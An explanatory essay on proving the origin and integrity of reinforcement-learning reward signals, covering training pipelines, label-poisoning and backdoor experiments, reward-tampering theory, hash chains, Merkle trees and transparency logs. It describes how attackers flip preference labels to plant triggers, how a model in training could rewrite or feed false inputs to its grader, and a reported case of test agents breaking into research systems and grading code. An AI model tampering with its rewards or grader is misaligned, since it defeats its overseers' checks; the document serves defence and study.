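# Cryptographic provenance and tamper-evidence for training and reward signals

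## What is a reward signal, and what would proving its origin involve?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, some process scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. That score is the reward signal. In the textbook setting, it comes from the environment and the designer cannot alter it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 while the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. For a language model, people have to decide what counts as a good answer, build something that turns that decision into a number, and pass the number through many layers of software before it affects the weights. Anyone who can change the number along the way can change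 what the model learns.

Provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Software companies already sign their programs so that customers can check such a record. The same approach might work for rewards, depending on what a reward is in a real training run and which of several different claims one wants to prove.

### From a task to a weight update

Lambert notes that developers of the most complex models do not publish full details of their training. The best view of the pathway therefore comes from open projects. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Prime Intellect, describes one such pathway from end to end.

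The process starts with a row in a dataset, which holds a prompt and whatever the scoring will need later, such as the correct answer or a set of test cases. The model works on the prompt and produces a rollout, which is one attempt recorded for training (also called an episode when the model acts in an environment). One or more reward functions read the prompt, the rollout and the correct answer, and each returns a number. The software weights these numbers and combines them into the final reward. A lightweight process, the orchestrator, collects finished rollouts with their rewards, packs them into batches and sends them to the trainer, which computes the update to the model's weights. The new weights go back to the machines that generate rollouts, and the loop repeats.

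Each update in that run took about 25 minutes and used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 4,096 scores. The run used 60 machines, 44 to generate rollouts and 16 for training, and tested the model's programs in more than 4,000 sandboxes (isolated containers for running untrusted code).

Other projects add more stops. For its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI ran test cases on AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs in the cloud, and held finished rollouts in a queue until the trainer read them. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Kim, Aggarwal and colleagues put the model that judged answers on separate machines and relayed its verdicts to the trainer through litellm, a third-party library. For the earlier *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect let untrusted machines generate the rollouts and kept only the weight updates on trusted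 ones. A 0 could become a 1 at any of these stops, whether in the dataset row, the reward function's code, the message, the queue or the trainer's memory.

### Where the number comes from

Reward signals first came from human judgement. A labeller sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some algorithms train the language model directly on those picks, but the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses them to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score. The reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The label is the easiest part of a comparison to change, and swapping "chosen" and "rejected" reverses the preference the model learns from it. Even without tampering, the data's origin is often poorly documented. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning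 and Human Feedback* (2023) reports that developers sometimes calibrate the data across individual labellers, and that they do not always document or share how they decide to do so.

The reward model then stands in for the labellers. Its usual form rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the network gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

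P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

so a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, and adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. This is awkward for anyone who has to check a record, because a lone score of 2.3 is neither plausible nor implausible. To check it one must know which network, in which version, read which text, and then either run that network again or obtain a proof that somebody did. A provider who quietly swaps in a cheaper network leaves nothing odd-looking behind.

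Graders, which many papers call verifiers, are programs that score a rollout. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes graders that compare an answer with a known correct one, graders that execute the model's code, and graders that check a constraint such as the required format. *Olmo 3* used all three kinds. Its mathematics grader compared answers by symbolic algebra, its code grader ran test cases, and its instruction-following grader gave a reward of 1 only if the answer met every constraint in the prompt. No simple program can grade open-ended chat, so a second language model scored it between 0 and 1.

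Changing the reference answer, deleting a test case or editing the judge's instructions can change a grader's score even if its code stays the same. One grader can also combine several sources of reward. The mathematics grader for *INTELLECT-3* first compared answers by rule, then had a language model recheck every answer marked wrong, because the rules rejected a noticeable share of correct ones. A score of 1 in that run's records could therefore come from either program, and a useful statement of its origin would have to name which one.

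### What one score does

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used way of turning scores into updates. The model answers the same prompt several times. The algorithm takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is called the answer's advantage. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it does not push answers with zero advantage either way.

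If four answers are scored 1, 0, 0, 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the second score is flipped to 1, the two answers marked 1 get +1 each and the other two get −1. The flipped answer is now encouraged instead of discouraged, but the other three change too. The answer that really was right is encouraged about 40% less, and the remaining wrong ones are discouraged more. If the first score is flipped instead, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, and no answer differs from the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose rollouts all get the same score contributes nothing, however many of them were wrong. Variants of the algorithm change the numbers more than the pattern. The one in *Olmo 3* does not divide by the standard deviation, so the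 original group yields +0.75 and −0.25, and the group with the second score flipped yields +0.5 and −0.5.

One wrong score among thousands has little effect on training. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a small model on grade-school mathematics and flipped 10% of the grader's verdicts at random. Two runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from exact grading, so there was no measurable loss. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped the verdicts for whole groups at once in a coding task, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. Average performance stayed within one point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20%, though the confidence intervals allow for losses of three or four points. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that a grader's errors mainly slow learning as long as the grader is more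 likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. If it is more likely to pass a wrong answer, training drives the model towards wrong answers.

Random errors in rewards cancel out because they have no consistent direction. Someone who alters rewards deliberately can choose the direction, so we can't assume those changes will cancel out too. Cryptography is meant to guard against these deliberate changes.

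### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every scheme for protecting such records uses two standard tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, typically 256 bits. A small change to the data gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and anyone with the matching public key can check.

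Together they make a record tamper-evident, which means that people can detect later changes but are not prevented from making them. This guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is the set of people, keys, code and hardware that must behave correctly. A signature proves that somebody used a certain key on a certain message, but not that the right person had the key.

### Six claims in one question

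The claim that a reward is authentic combines at least six separate claims, and a method that establishes one of them may provide no evidence for the others.

| Claim | What it asserts | How it could fail for the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An authorised person, reward model or grader issued the score | Somebody other than the grader writes the scores |
| Integrity | Nobody changed the score after its issue | The second score becomes 1 while it waits in the queue |
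| Binding | The score belongs to this rollout and is not a replay | Somebody attaches the first answer's genuine 1 to the second answer |
| Completeness | The record leaves no score out | One of the wrong answers disappears |
| Computation | The agreed grader or reward model produced the score | An older grader with weaker tests runs instead |
| Use | The training run applied these scores and no others | The trainer reads a different file |

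If the grader signs each score and its key is safe, the signature proves only that the score came from the grader and has not been changed. A signature on the score alone does not link it to a particular answer, so anyone with a copy of a signed "1" can attach it to any number of wrong answers. To prevent this, the grader can sign the score together with a hash of the task and the rollout, plus a nonce (a number used only once) so that an old message cannot pass for a new one.

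Even a flawless proof of computation can fail to bind a score to the request and model it is supposed to belong to. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) took a generic cryptographic proof that a neural network had computed a score, then replaced details of the surrounding record, such as the request or the model. The proof stayed valid through all six kinds of substitution because nothing in it referred to those details. This baseline covered only two small models, but the weakness lies in what the proof covers and would be the same for a large network. In the paper's own system, the checker (the program or party that verifies the proof) accepts a score only together with its request, model and numerical settings, and it rejected the corresponding swaps.

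Completeness is easy to overlook because every score that remains can be genuine. Removing one wrong answer from the group of four leaves scores of 1, 0, 0, which give +1.41 and −0.71 instead of +1.73 and −0.58. Removing the right answer leaves three equal scores, so the model learns nothing from the group. A checker cannot require every rollout to appear in the update, because trainers discard some for good reasons. In the *INTELLECT-3* run, the software masked out code answers whose sandbox had failed, dropped rollouts that more than eight successive versions of the model had contributed to, and retired prompts that the model always solved. A useful record would have to keep each discarded rollout and the reason for discarding it, in something like an append-only log where a silent deletion would be detectable.

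The claim about how scores are used is the one that depends on the trainer itself. Hou encountered a harmless, related problem when the evaluation code used the training reward instead of calling the exact grader. As a result, runs that rewarded only correct formatting appeared to reach nearly 100% accuracy at each of 80 steps. The numbers were genuine outputs of a working grader, but the program had read the wrong ones. Signatures on the scores would not have helped unless the evaluation code also checked which grader had signed them. Showing that a finished set of weights resulted from a particular set of scores is harder still, because the evidence has to cover the training computation as well as its input data.

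None of the six claims addresses whether the reward was any good. Liao and colleagues state that they do not claim to prove a reward model well trained, unbiased or aligned. For example, all six claims could have held for the rewards in Hou's formatting-only runs. The grader worked exactly as written, and the model learned to produce well-formed answers 97% of the time, but the two runs gained only 30% and 16% as much accuracy as exact grading did.

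## Who could alter a reward signal, and what happens when they do?

How much harm an attacker can do by changing rewards depends on what they can access. Published work on poisoning, outsourced scoring and reward tampering covers six kinds of attacker, who differ mainly in their access.

### What each attacker can reach

A dishonest labeller has the narrowest access. Labellers can lie about their own preferences, and in some projects they also write the prompts, but they can't alter other people's labels, the reward model or the trainer. A dishonest label makes none of the six claims false. An authorised person issued it, nobody changed it afterwards, and it belongs to the right pair of answers, so a signature on it would be valid. Once somebody suspects the labeller, they can use signed records to find everything else that person submitted.

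An outsider with no role in the project can tamper with stored data after gaining write access to a place where labels or scores are kept, such as a cloud folder or a public dataset that the developer will download. The outsider can alter a score (integrity), delete one (completeness), move a genuine score to a different rollout (binding) or add invented records (origin). If the same store holds test cases or reference answers, the outsider can also change what the grader computes without changing any scores. Signatures suit this case best, since write access to a file does not give the outsider the signing key.

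An insider at the developer may hold that key. Engineers who maintain the grader, the queue and the trainer's configuration can break any of the six claims, including the claim about use. For example, an insider could deliberately point a trainer at the wrong file, much as Hou's evaluation code accidentally read the wrong scores. Signatures do little to stop insiders who are authorized to sign, so protecting against them requires dividing control, for example by having a different team or company hold the keys or keep the log.

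A service that runs a reward model for paying customers can save money by secretly using a smaller, cheaper network (computation) or by returning an old score for a new answer (binding). Even if the service doesn't intend to steer anyone's model, the cheaper network's errors are unlikely to be random. If it scores long answers too highly, for example, it will do so consistently, and models trained on its scores will learn to favor long answers.

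In a distributed run such as *INTELLECT-2*, an untrusted machine belongs to someone outside the developer. The owner can resubmit an old rollout as a new one, which breaks binding, or withhold unwanted rollouts, which breaks completeness. If the machine also computes or relays scores, the owner can invent or change them, which breaks origin, integrity and computation as well. The owner can also have a different, cheaper model write the answers. A trusted grader would then score each answer correctly, and all six claims would hold despite the false rollout, because they are claims about scores.

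The sixth attacker is the model in training. It has no key, but it often runs code, sometimes on the same machine that later runs the tests. It can reach whatever its sandbox allows and whatever it manages to break into. It is the only attacker that training can make better at tampering, because the algorithm reinforces any interference that earns a high score.

### Experiments with poisoned labels

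The best measurements concern labels. Poisoning means putting false or malicious examples or labels into training data. Attackers usually do this to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, asked whether a dishonest labeller could plant a backdoor that switches off a model's refusal of harmful requests. Their labeller writes harmful prompts that end in a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated this on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which the worker who wrote each prompt also ranked its answers. In a chosen share of comparisons, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels. They then trained reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and counted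 how often each scored the safer of two answers higher.

The clean 7-billion-parameter model was correct on 73% of test pairs, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced accuracy on prompts with the trigger to 42.5%, worse than guessing, and poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at 74% even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

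A corrupted reward model does not automatically produce a corrupted language model. When Rando and Tramèr trained language models against their poisoned reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm the classic method uses for this step), the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were false, or roughly 2,100 labels instead of 212. Going from 4% to 5% lowered the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts only from 30.4% to 28.2%, but the final language model went from safe to unsafe. Rando and Tramèr explain that accuracy captures only part of the effect. More poisoning also makes the reward model more confident in its wrong preferences and puts more triggered prompts into the PPO phase, which gives the language model more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it.

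The threshold depended on the set-up. With two passes through the PPO data instead of one, 3% was enough, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when all the false labels concerned murder, but then the effect hardly spread to other topics. The experiment assumed that the developer reused the labellers' prompts in the PPO phase and did not check labels for sabotage. Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical in real projects, and noted that having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers would make the attack harder.

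Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected to the trigger, arguing in *RLHFPoison* that labellers can normally only rank answers and that a strange word repeated across the dataset is easy to spot. Their method, RankPoison, only flips labels. They wanted the model to write longer answers, which are less conspicuous than harmful content and cost more where companies charge by length. From an open dataset of 330,000 comparisons, they took pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. They discarded those where a flip would most disturb the model's safety training, then flipped the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the total.

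With RankPoison, the average answer grew from 63 tokens (word fragments) to 86, and the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73.10% of prompts. Randomly flipping the same number of labels, among pairs where the shorter answer had won, produced a longer answer on 57.09% of prompts. RankPoison's carefully selected flips also raised the share of harmful answers less, from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random flips. A developer watching only the safety results would therefore have had less reason for alarm after the more effective attack.

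Both experiments trained a separate reward model. Some algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), don't use one, so false labels don't have to pass through a second stage. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned DPO training on the dataset that Rando and Tramèr had used. Their study, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, first published in 2024, reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to elicit harmful answers, while PPO had needed 4% or more.

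That comparison needs some unpacking, because the 0.5% were not just any labels. The researchers first trained a model on the clean data, used it to rank all the comparisons by their influence on learning, and then poisoned the ones at the top. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting models' answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, after five passes through the data, the ratings were:

| Share poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by influence |
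|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Random poisoning had no visible effect until about 4% of the labels were poisoned, which is close to the threshold under PPO. Chosen labels did as much damage at 0.5% as random ones did at 4%. The damage also depended on the number of training passes. After only two, the 0.5% of chosen labels had raised the rating to just 2.09, against 1.99 for random ones. The study is therefore good evidence that selection greatly reduces the number of labels an attacker must poison under DPO, but weaker evidence that DPO is easier to poison in general. (Rando and Tramèr had also tried poisoning the most harmful conversations first, but this corrupted their reward models about as much as random choice did.) Attacks without a trigger still required poisoning a large share of the labels.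 On another model, Mistral 7B, flipping a chosen 25% of the labels did about as much as flipping a random 50%.

How much provenance helps depends on who could have carried out these attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues ranked the whole dataset with a model trained on the clean version of it. The ranking did not transfer well between models, as the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two. RankPoison also needed the whole dataset and a clean reward model. A labeller who sees one pair at a time has neither. Somebody who can edit the finished dataset might have both, but would have to change labels after the labellers had issued them. Signatures made at the moment of labelling would expose those changes, so they can catch the attacker best placed to use the most efficient poisoning in these experiments. They can't catch a malicious labeller,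 who is mostly left with less efficient methods.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

All three studies give their results as percentages, but the number of labels an attacker must corrupt may not grow in proportion to the number a developer collects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters during pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

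It is unclear whether this holds for preference labels, and an earlier result from Rando and Tramèr suggests it may not. They found that two passes over data with 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the two passes exposed the model to more poisoned prompts. They concluded that the share of poisoned data matters more than the absolute number. But they changed the number of passes and kept the dataset at one size, so their experiment provides little evidence about what happens when clean data grows. The pretraining experiments did vary the amount of clean data, but for a different kind of training.

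How complete a record of labels has to be depends on whether an attacker must alter a certain share of them or only a certain number. A developer who can account for 99.9% of a million labels still has a thousand of unknown origin. Those thousand are probably harmless if the share matters, but not if a few hundred well-placed examples are enough at any scale.

The preference experiments are also dated. They used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and newer training runs take many of their rewards from graders. A dishonest labeller can't corrupt those rewards, but anyone who can edit the graders' test cases or reference answers can. Unlike a false label, one false test case affects every rollout on its task.

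### When the model does the tampering

Researchers studied the sixth attacker in theory before it became a practical problem. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task people want done, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. (An agent here is any system that chooses actions to maximise reward.) Reward tampering is when the agent interferes with the process that produces the observed reward. It differs from exploiting a badly written reward function, where the agent collects points its designers never meant to give but leaves the scoring unchanged.

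The paper divides tampering into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, its output, or the human feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program intact but falsifies what the program reads. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

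A small grid world shows how the incentive arises. An agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and its reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend the agent to receive a = 1 for each diamond in the goal area and b = −1 for each rock. By mistake, the program starts with values that reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the values. The agent can also flip the values itself by stepping on two tiles. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is −1, but an agent that has set both values to 1 receives 3. An optimal standard agent therefore changes the values and collects all the diamonds and rocks.

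Everitt and colleagues call a change to the reward function an instrumental goal if the agent can make it and gets more reward as a result. They look for these goals in causal diagrams. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, the agent has no such incentive to change the function. If there is a path, the agent may have one, but the method can't prove that it does.

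Their main remedy for function tampering is to change what the agent maximises. A standard agent at step k tries to maximise the sum over future steps t of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at step t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. Since its actions can affect Θ_t, it can increase this sum by changing the function. The modified agent instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), which judges every future state by the reward function in force now, so it no longer gains from having a later function that gives higher rewards.

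Whether this works also depends on how the agent plans. If it considers how a later reward function will change its behaviour, it has a reason to protect the present one, even when the present one is wrong. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though its present function will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to resist or seek correction, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Another design treats people's feedback as evidence about what they really want, but the agent may seek too much evidence, as in the paper's example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

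Input tampering needs a separate remedy, because an agent can faithfully optimize its reward function and still give it false inputs. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The proposed remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image, since an agent that knows it taped up a picture doesn't believe the picture is a diamond. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes sees enough to tell whether the task is getting done.

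These designs remove an agent's motive to alter its reward signal, but not its ability to do so. The proofs assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and Everitt and colleagues accept that in many settings their assumptions won't fully hold. The designs also don't supply a good reward function or protect against a labeller or outsider who supplies false feedback. They apply to idealised agents that learn while they act, and the paper leaves practical algorithms and testing to later work.

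Cryptography, by contrast, leaves the motive for tampering in place and tries to make tampering difficult or visible. Everitt and colleagues write of isolating or encrypting the reward process, "We do not expect such solutions to scale indefinitely with agent ...". This judgement is not backed by an experiment, and it concerns prevention more than detection. But they identify the weak point, which is that keys, logs and checkers are all on computers that a sufficiently capable agent might also reach.

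On July 19, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's own research systems. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI #195*. An outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers events only up to July 13, so it can't confirm this part. The incident shows agents reaching the kind of settings and code that a reward process depends on, but the agents were taking a test, so it does not show a model rewriting the rewards it was training on. A model that has read the grading code can write answers to fit the tests, but reading the code breaks none of the six claims, because none of them requires the grader to stay secret.

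An agent that rewrites the grader or its output breaks computation, integrity or origin, and a signature or proof may reveal the tampering. Planting a false file for the grader to read breaks none of these properties, because the right program ran, it scored its input correctly, and the score is attached to the right rollout.

### Attackers and claims

In the table, "yes" means the attacker can make the claim false with the access described above, before anyone adds protection. The model has two rows because the answer depends on the kind of tampering.

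| Attacker | Origin | Integrity | Binding | Completeness | Computation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest labeller | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Outsider who changes stored data | yes | yes | yes | yes | if tests or reference answers are in the store | no |
| Insider at the developer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward service that cuts corners | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
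| Untrusted machine in a distributed run | if it handles scores | if it handles scores | yes | yes | if it handles scores | no |
| Model that changes the reward function or its output | yes | yes | with wider access | with wider access | yes | with wider access |
| Model that changes what the reward function reads | no | no | no | no | no | no |

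## What can commitments, signatures and transparency logs prove about a record of rewards?

The standard tools detect an outsider's edits to stored scores by hashing a long record to a short value that anyone can recompute. This only works if the checker has a copy of the original value that the attacker can't replace, and most of the difficulties are in securing that copy.

### Commitments and hash chains

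A commitment lets a grader fix a score before revealing it. The grader picks a long random nonce, hashes the score together with the nonce, and publishes the hash. Later it reveals the score and nonce, and anyone can hash them again to check that the result matches. The commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about the score from the published hash, and binding if nobody can later reveal a different score that matches it. The commitment is binding because finding two inputs with the same hash is hard. Hiding requires the nonce because a score that can only be 0 or 1 would otherwise have only two possible hashes, and anyone could compute both and compare them with the published one.

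A hash chain does the same for a sequence of records. It starts from an agreed value h₀, and each step hashes the next record together with the previous hash:

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ record_t)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Editing the first record changes h₁, which changes h₂, and so on up to the last hash. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that two different sequences can't end in the same hash unless somebody finds two different inputs for which H gives the same output.

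The last hash still has to be stored somewhere safe. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can edit the first record, recompute every later hash, and leave a consistent chain. A checker can detect the change only by comparing the new last hash with an older copy, or by checking it against a signature that the attacker couldn't forge.

### Four scores in a Merkle tree

Checking one record against the end of a hash chain requires rehashing everything after it. A Merkle tree allows the check with much less computation. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify the tree for certificates but note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

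Suppose each record for the group of four rollouts with scores 1, 0, 0, 0 holds the task, the rollout, the grader's version and the score.

```
              root
            /      \
           g        h
          / \      / \
         a   b    c   d
         |   |    |   |
 score   1   0    0   0
```

The log operator hashes each of four records to get a, b, c and d, then hashes a with b to get g, and c with d to get h. Hashing g with h gives the root, a 32-byte value that depends on all four records. The specification requires different marker bytes in front of records and pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The operator signs the root together with the number of records.

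Suppose a checker wants to confirm the second score, which is 0. The checker has the second record, its position in the list and the signed root. The operator supplies two hashes, a and h, which make up the inclusion proof. The checker then:

1. hashes the record to get b;
2. hashes a with b to get g;
3. hashes g with h to get a root;
4. compares that root with the signed one.

If somebody has changed the second score to 1, the first step gives a different b, which changes g and the root, so the comparison fails. To hide the change, the attacker would need a replacement for a or h that still gives the original root, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The other three records still pass because their proofs use the stored hashes, not the edited record, so the failure shows which record changed. If the attacker also recomputes b, g and the root, all four records fail against the signed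 root.

The proofs stay small as the log grows. One update in the *INTELLECT-3* run used 4,096 scores, and a proof for any one would need 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

A second kind of proof, the consistency proof, shows that a longer log still contains a shorter one unchanged. If three scores are added to a tree of four, the new root is the hash of the old root together with a value l that covers the new scores. A checker who kept the old root needs only l to confirm that the first four records are still there in the same order. If the operator had altered one of them, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to the old root. For a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

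### One edited reward

Liu (2026) tried such a check on reward data in *Auditability Is Not One Property*. Liu trained eight small networks on each of two standard control exercises, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. The software wrote every step and every weight update to a hash chain. The chains for both exercises cover about 4.3 million steps, and all of them passed verification afterwards.

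Liu then copied one trace, a record of 100,000 decisions in the pole-balancing exercise, and changed the reward in the copy's first entry without recomputing the chain. The checking program rejected the copy at step 1 because the hashes did not match.

Any other result would have meant a bug or a broken hash function. The test covered one edit to one trace, and the chain was not updated to match, which made the edit as easy to catch as possible. The trace also came from a policy Liu had assembled from the eight trained networks, so its rewards had not been used in training. Liu warns against reading much into the result. A valid chain shows that nobody altered the stored record afterwards, but not that the record came from the stated training procedure or that the logger was honest.

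Liu's checking program also repeats each recorded action in the simulator from the same starting point and requires exactly the same reward. This test matters more against a careful attacker, because somebody who edited a reward and then recomputed the whole chain would pass the hash check but should fail the replay. Replay works here because the simulated cart behaves identically every time, though Liu did not test it across different hardware. A grader that runs fixed test cases is nearly as repeatable. A human judgement can't be replayed, so a human label depends entirely on the record made at the time.

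The choice of fields to hash also matters. An early version of Liu's ledger included a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two identical runs produced different hashes. Omitting a field that matters is worse, because nobody can detect a change to it from the hash. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a proposal for agents that build up their own skills, derives rewards from hashed bundles of evidence that identify the version of the grader, the tools and the test environment. It requires whoever builds the system to provide append-only storage, manage the signing keys and keep the running model separate from the grader.

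### A ledger for a training run

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ledger that tracks training from the data to the finished weights. The aim is to pay sellers of training data according to how much their data helped.

Before training starts, the trainer computes a Merkle root over the list of document IDs and commits to the initial weights. After each step or checkpoint, the trainer adds an entry to a hash chain. The entry contains the step number, the IDs of the documents in that batch, the model's test results and a commitment to the new weights. An auditor later recomputes the Merkle root and replays the chain. The auditor also checks that the first and last commitments match the expected starting weights and the finished model, and that the reported results agree with the entries.

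Xu and colleagues state that these checks do not verify that the training was carried out correctly. A trainer could list one batch, train on another and commit to the resulting weights, and the ledger would still pass these checks. Ruling this out requires proof of the computation itself.

The data record has gaps too. The root covers document IDs, so somebody could replace a document's text without changing the root unless the ID depends on the text. The software also duplicates the last node when a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes, so three documents give the same root as those three plus a second copy of the third. The certificate logs avoid this ambiguity by pairing nodes differently and signing the number of entries.

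The ledger has not been seriously tested. The main experiment tested the pricing formula with a small classifier, not a language model, and used 12 training examples in each of three subjects. It included no attempt to tamper with the ledger. The ledger's entries also contain no rewards, because the proposal is for ordinary training data.

### Scores that never reach the log

All these methods protect entries once they exist. Certificate Transparency also gives people a reason to create them, because browsers can reject a certificate that arrives without a signed receipt from a log. The receipt is the operator's promise to include the certificate, and it is evidence against the operator if the certificate never appears in the log. The Go programming language has a stricter version. According to Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the command that downloads a package also verifies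 an inclusion proof for it.

A trainer that rejected every score without an inclusion proof would get the same protection, but only for the scores it received. If someone generates a rollout, scores it and discards it before logging, no trace remains. A checker can notice the omission only if they know how many entries to expect. In the *INTELLECT-3* run, each prompt had 16 rollouts, so a record with 15 would look suspicious unless it explained the missing one. But a machine could produce 20 rollouts and log only a selected 16, and the record would look complete. To catch that, someone outside the machine would have to count the attempts.

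People also have to read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checking the operator's behaviour, which standard software can do, from checking whether the entries are safe to rely on, which works differently for every kind of log. A website's owner knows which certificates they ordered and can object to any others. For rewards, the labellers and whoever runs the grader are best placed to object, because they know which scores they issued.

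Few others are likely to get access to the log, because prompts and rollouts are valuable and a developer would probably keep it private. Publishing only hashes hides the contents unless outsiders can guess them. Valsorda faced this problem with email addresses, where an attacker could hash millions of likely addresses and look for matches. He used a keyed function whose results only the operator can compute but anyone can verify.

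### Two versions of the same log

An operator can cheat without altering any published entry by showing different versions of the log to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose the auditor sees the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 while the trainer sees 1, 1, 0, 0. Each version has its own root, a genuine signature and valid proofs, so neither party can find anything wrong alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods don't prevent this, so they treat each log as a trusted third party.

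The two parties can expose the operator by comparing the roots it signed for the same number of entries. If the roots differ, the operator has signed two incompatible histories. In some newer logs, independent parties called witnesses make this comparison, each keeping the last root it saw. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the previous one. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, anyone relying on the log can require signatures from several witnesses before accepting a proof.

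A witness never examines the entries, so it would sign for a log full of false scores as long as new entries were only appended. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs for signatures, pointed out that if the user and the monitor rely on entirely different witnesses, the operator could show each a different tree without anyone noticing.

Witnesses need only roots and consistency proofs, so a developer could use outside witnesses for a private reward log without showing them any rollouts. But independent witnesses are scarce. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 dedicated devices, all backed by a single team. Its witness page lists staging services, and the team is still preparing one for production.

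An accident can also put a log of this kind permanently out of use. In June 2021, a single bit flipped in Yeti 2022, a public certificate log with more than 65 million entries. Ayer (2021) reports in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that his monitoring software found that the published entries no longer matched the signed root. The operator had already signed the wrong root and could not repair the log without finding a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which is computationally infeasible. The log had to stop accepting entries. Web users noticed nothing, because certificates carry receipts from several logs. A training run with only one log would have no such backup, and its auditors couldn't tell from the mismatch alone whether an attack or a hardware fault had caused it.

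### Who decides which keys count?

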